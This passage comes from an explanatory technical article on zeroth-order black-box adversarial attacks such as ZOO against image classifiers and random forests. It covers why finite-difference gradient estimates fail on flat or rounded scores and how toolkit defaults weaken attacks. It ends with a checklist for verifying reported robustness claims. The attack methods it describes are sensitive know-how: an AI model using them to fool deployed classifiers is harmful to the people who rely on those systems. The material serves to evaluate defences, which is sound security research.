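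One defence multiplies the logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10. Javeri and colleagues suspect that flat scores also contribute to its effect. Large factors can push one score to 1 and the rest to 0, which removes the slope of a loss based on probabilities.

A *random forest* has flat scores because it averages the votes of many decision trees, each of which compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Moving a pixel changes nothing until the pixel crosses a threshold, so finite differences with a small step are exactly zero almost everywhere. The true gradient is zero there too, so more accurate arithmetic or more random directions would not help.

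An example for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox applies ZOO to a forest of ten trees trained on 200 MNIST digits. Each threshold in the trees lies midway between two pixel values from the training images. These are 8-bit values, so the threshold is at least 0.002 away from both, which is 20 times ZOO's usual step. The example uses a step of 0.25 instead, and 0.2 for a smaller dataset of flower measurements. The attack lowered the forest's accuracy from 100% to 28.5% on the training digits and from 59.5% to 35.0% on test digits. With such a large step, the finite difference tests whether a big change to one pixel would shift some trees' predictions in the attack's favor, rather than measuring a local slope.

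### Default settings

A finite-difference step chosen for tabular data or decision forests may be far too large for a neural network's image input. The documentation of Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* lists a step of 0.2 and ten search rounds of 20 single-coordinate iterations each, with image resizing and importance sampling off. These settings allow 400 queries, not counting checks for success, which is fewer than two iterations of the published attack use.

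An attack with these settings would almost certainly fail on a CIFAR-10 image. Adam moves a coordinate by about 0.01 per update, so 20 updates to different coordinates produce an L2 distortion of about 0.045. ZOO's successful untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 needed an average distortion of 0.200. A report that gives only the attack's name and success rate omits the settings that determine the result.

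### Checking a reported result

1. **Count the zero differences.** Do this for about 100 probes at the original image and again where the attack stopped. Many zeros point to stored pixels, rounded or flat scores, or a probe that is too small. Also submit each image several times, since noise can hide a flat score by making every difference non-zero.

2. **Compare the estimates with the true gradient.** With the weights, compute the exact slope along each probed direction, using the classifier without any wrapper. The measured slopes should correlate almost perfectly with the exact ones. A strong negative correlation means that the returned loss runs backwards. The cosine of the combined estimate will be small even in a sound attack: with 100 random directions, about 0.18 in a space of 3,072 coordinates and 0.019 on a full Inception-v3 image. Chance alone gives about a tenth of those values,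 so a cosine no larger than that means the estimate is useless.

3. **Vary $h$ and $q$.** True slopes stay about the same over a range of probe steps. Slopes that shrink tenfold when $h$ grows tenfold are mostly noise, and zeros that disappear at a larger step point to rounding or thresholds. Quadrupling the number of directions should roughly double the cosine while $q$ is much smaller than the number of search coordinates. If it does not, the error is probably a bias that more directions cannot remove.

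4. **Plot success against the number of queries.** A curve that is still rising at the limit means that the attack ran out of queries. One that levels off almost immediately, as GCD's figures suggest, points to an attack that is stuck.

5. **Run a white-box attack with the same distortion limit.** If it succeeds, the model is not robust at that limit, whatever the score-based attack found. For a randomised model, average the gradients over repeated runs and classify each adversarial image several times, so that one unlucky draw does not count as a success. The comparison can also expose a weak white-box attack. Khan and colleagues found that ZOO succeeded in 99% to 100% of attacks on networks trained with defensive distillation, which had defeated early gradient attacks.

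6. **Run a gradient-free attack and adapt it to the defence.** Square Attack needs only to compare losses, so it can work where small finite differences fail. It still relies on the returned scores, and a defence that alters them calls for changes like those that Fu and colleagues tried. The figure to report is the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks produced.
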